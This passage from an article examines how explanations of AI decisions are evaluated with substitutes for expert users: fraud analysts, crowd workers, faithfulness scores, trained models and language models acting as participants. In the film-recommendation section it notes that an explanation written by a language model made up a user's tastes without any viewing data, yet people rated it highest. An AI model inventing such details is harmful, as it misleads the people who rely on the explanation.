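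| The same, with random factors | Not tested | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56 |
| The same, with irrelevant factors | Not tested | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62 |

One change was the share of fraud, which the first study had raised to 50% and the second kept at the actual rate of 15%. The share affects accuracy because the analysts approved most transactions, which is a poor strategy when half of them are fraudulent. If the first study had used 15% fraud and its analysts had still caught fraud and rejected honest customers at the same rates, their accuracy would have been about 77% with the transaction alone and 80% with SHAP, so they would no longer have done best without the model.

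The second study also replaced accuracy with the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions. Its weights count future sales as well as the current one. Approving an honest $100 order is worth $400, rejecting it costs $80 and approving a fraudulent one costs $300. With LIME, analysts had the highest accuracy and also the greatest losses, because they let more fraud through than they did with the score alone. (None of the differences in losses between the explanations was significant.)

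Analysts could now also refer a suspicious transaction to a senior colleague, as they do at work. The times in the table include an assumed ten minutes for each referral. Each condition had 500 transactions, up from 200 or 300, and two new conditions showed placebo explanations.

These changes happened together, so nobody can say which one mattered most. The fraud rate alone does not explain why the gap between SHAP and the score alone closed, since at 15% fraud SHAP would still lead by about seven points on the first study's figures. The gap closed mainly because analysts did far better with the score alone the second time, catching 49% of the fraud compared with 25% before. A more realistic mix of transactions may have helped them. But the first result may also have been partly chance, because the 95% margin of error on SHAP's 8.7-point lead was about nine points. Amarasinghe and colleagues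 describe that lead as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues had reported that it was not.

The second result is also limited. Decisions took significantly longer with SHAP and TreeInterpreter than with the score alone, but the revenue results are uncertain enough that SHAP could have cut losses by about a quarter or raised them by more than that. The conditions also came in a fixed order, and three analysts are too few to represent the profession.

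The analysts' opinions were a poor guide to their results. They were sure of their decision 24% of the time with the score alone and 36% of the time with LIME, but their losses were greatest with LIME. They rated the random and irrelevant factors much lower than the real explanations, but their losses were about the same with both. LIME was the least popular method in the first study, but in the second the same analysts rated the information as high quality most often when they had LIME.

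### Crowd workers in place of experts

Some of the same researchers at Carnegie Mellon University then studied how to match scientific papers with reviewers. Senior academics make these matches, and an experiment inside a conference's own system would have been slow. In *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 271 crowd workers instead matched short summaries to news articles. Each question had three candidate articles, each with a similarity score from a language model.

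On the hard questions, workers who saw only the scores chose correctly 46.6% of the time. Those who also saw SHAP highlights were right 35.2% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Highlights from the team's own method, which marked the sentences most similar to the summary, raised accuracy to 58.6%. Most workers in every group that saw highlights found them helpful, even where accuracy fell.

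The SHAP result is less surprising given that the article with the highest score was correct only a third of the time on these questions, so SHAP was explaining scores that were no better than chance. The questions also suited the team's method, which looked for matching details, because the researchers had added a detail from the correct article to the summary to make sure that only one article was correct. Choosing a reviewer seldom depends on one such detail. In *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023), two of the researchers describe plans for more realistic tests. They also conclude from the fraud and matching projects that existing methods "are not useful for decision-making", but three analysts and one simplified task are too little evidence for such a broad conclusion.

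It is unknown whether experts would have reacted like the crowd workers. Giving laypeople and professionals the same test would provide the best evidence, but such comparisons are hard to find. Furby and colleagues studied both groups, but the doctors diagnosed skin lesions while the laypeople played blackjack. In *Towards Better User Requirements*, Nguyen and Zhu (2022) argue, without measurements, that crowd workers represent no particular field, need or context of use.

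The argument is plausible for the hospital example, because a crowd worker can learn that lactate raised the score but can't know that a fast heart rate is normal for this patient. It is harder to predict whether testing on crowd workers would make an explanation look better or worse than it is. In the insulin study by He and colleagues, less experienced clinicians accounted for most of the gain in accuracy, so people with no training might gain even more. But they might also misread a chart that any nurse would understand.

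Crowd workers are sometimes close to the intended users, as in the study by Buçinca and colleagues of an app for the general public that estimates the fat in a meal. Students are a more doubtful choice when they already know the technology. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) recruited 28 student volunteers who were generally interested in AI research, and 18 of them rated their familiarity with language models at the highest level.

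### Computed scores and trained models

Researchers can compute a score for an explanation without any participants. They often prefer counterfactual explanations that ask for small changes, assuming that people will find them easier to follow. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) describes a Japanese study that gives this assumption some support. Participants imagined that a bank had refused them a loan, and their willingness to carry out a plan was moderately correlated with the size of the changes it required. But willingness in an imagined case doesn't show that people would carry out the plan or that it would work.

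Brevity was a worse guide to people's ratings in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026), where 216 people rated explanations of film recommendations. Longer explanations got higher ratings (a rank correlation of 0.46), and so did explanations that were harder to read. These ratings are also opinions, and the longer explanations may have been better in other ways.

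The second fraud study indirectly tests whether more faithful explanations improve decisions. Randomly chosen factors don't explain why the model gave its score, so any sensible measure of faithfulness should rank them below SHAP. Yet analysts lost no more revenue with random factors than with SHAP. A faithfulness score can show that an explanation misdescribes the model, but a more faithful explanation won't necessarily help people make better decisions.

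A trained model comes closer to the decision itself. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, proposed the following procedure:

1. Collect past cases with known outcomes, along with everything a participant would see, including the explanation.
2. Train a separate model to predict the outcome from this material.
3. Repeat this for each kind of explanation and compare accuracy on new cases.

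If the model does no better with an explanation than without it, the explanation probably adds little information that is easy to use. Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, ran this test on the transactions from the second fraud study. Neither the trained models nor the study's analysts did significantly better with any explanation.

This agreement is weak evidence, because two small studies can both miss a real difference. Both studies ranked SHAP second and LIME last, but the trained models lost the least revenue with TreeInterpreter (7.1%, compared with 8.1% for SHAP and 9.7% for the score alone), while the analysts did best with the score alone and ranked third with TreeInterpreter. A team that had relied on the simulation would have chosen TreeInterpreter, which didn't help the analysts. On individual transactions, the trained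 models predicted analysts' decisions about as well as the original fraud score did.

Martin and colleagues say the method measures the information in an explanation and does not imitate a person. A trained model processes all 112 features of every transaction, while an analyst may not have time to read them all.

### Language models as participants

A language model can also answer a study's questions as if it were a participant. In an early test, *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) repeated an experiment on two kinds of explanation with seven models as the participants. The two best models reproduced six of the original experiment's nine statistical results. They did well when predicting an app's output but badly when rating their own confidence.

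Kenny and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, with 14 models and adapted versions of five human studies. They compared only the order in which people and models ranked the explanations, because a model can be wrong about every result and still get the order right. Let μ be people's average result with an explanation and ε the model's error in estimating it. If people do better with explanation i than with j, the model will preserve that order whenever

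|εᵢ − εⱼ| < |μᵢ − μⱼ|.

Suppose nurses are right 70% of the time with display A and 65% with display B. If a language model overestimates these figures by 10 and 8 points, it gives 80% and 73%, and A still ranks first. If it overestimates them by 4 and 12 points, it gives 74% and 77%, and the team picks the wrong display. Such errors are most likely to reverse the ranking when the displays are nearly equal, which is also when a team most needs help choosing.

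| Human study | What researchers measured | Average rank correlation, 14 models |
|---|---|---|
| Film recommendations | Stated interest in watching | 0.76 |
| Learning about blood alcohol | Accuracy on new cases | 0.71 |
| Predicting income with AI advice | Accuracy | 0.67 |
| Improving a health model | Model's accuracy after changes | 0.57 |
| Refused loans | Stated willingness to act | 0.51 |

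All the averages are positive, but the middle three studies each had only three conditions. Half of the six possible orders of three conditions correlate positively with the correct one, so random guessing would produce a positive correlation half the time. The averages are clearly better than guessing, but the models probably share many of their mistakes, so they shouldn't count as 14 independent tests.

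Only the study on improving a health model used professionals, 70 of them in healthcare. Two of the 14 models, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Claude 4.8 Opus, got the order of its conditions wrong more often than right. Newer or larger models weren't reliably better overall, and GPT-5 mini had the highest average. In a separate text-classification task, the models did so well unaided that explanations could add little, and Kenny and colleagues left the task out of their main results. Explanations could also add little for a model with more medical knowledge than the nurse it is supposed to represent.

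They suggest about 100 runs as a starting point, because the models' rankings were fairly stable by then. More runs make a model's ranking more consistent, but don't bring it closer to people's rankings.

Wardatzky and colleagues also had 14 language models rate the film explanations. Models and people agreed on the worst of the five versions but not on the order of the other four, which had very similar ratings. People disagreed with each other much more than the models did, so a panel of models can make users look more alike than they are.

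People and the models also differed on whether an explanation would help someone notice a wrong recommendation. People rated this quality highest of six, averaging 3.78 out of 5, while the models' average across a larger set of explanations was below 3. The models may have been closer to the truth, because the version people liked best came from a language model that had no information about the user's viewing history or how the recommender worked, and so had made up the user's tastes.

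### What substitutes are good for

The practical case for substitutes is strong. The two online experiments by Buçinca and colleagues cost less than $1,000 in participant payments, so the team could afford to repeat them. The second fraud study needed 3,500 decisions from three analysts who had other work to do. Their time would be wasted on testing a display with an unreadable label, which substitutes could catch first. Experiments with language models are even easier to repeat, at least when the developer has published the weights, because the same model remains available.

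| Substitute | Reasonable use | What still needs the intended users |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI's output | Checking that people can read an explanation | Whether they read it when they don't have to |
| Crowd workers or students | Finding confusing wording; testing products for the public | How professional knowledge changes decisions |
| Measure of faithfulness | Rejecting explanations that misdescribe the model | Whether a faithful explanation helps |
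| Trained model | Checking whether an explanation adds usable information | Attention, time pressure and outside knowledge |
| Language model | Trying out questions and comparing very different designs | Trust, confidence and choices between similar designs |

Most of these researchers present substitutes as a way to choose what to test on people, not as a replacement for human studies. *ConSim* (2025), which uses language models to compare explanations on a large scale, says the same. It also says that results from simulated users tend to correlate with those from human studies, but as evidence it cites only the early test that reproduced six of nine results.

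Even discarding poor explanations early is risky, because a team won't learn whether a discarded one would have worked unless it tests it, for example by including one rejected display in its trial with nurses. Low ratings are an especially risky reason to discard an explanation. In the film study, people and language models both gave their lowest ratings to the only version based on the path the recommender had followed.
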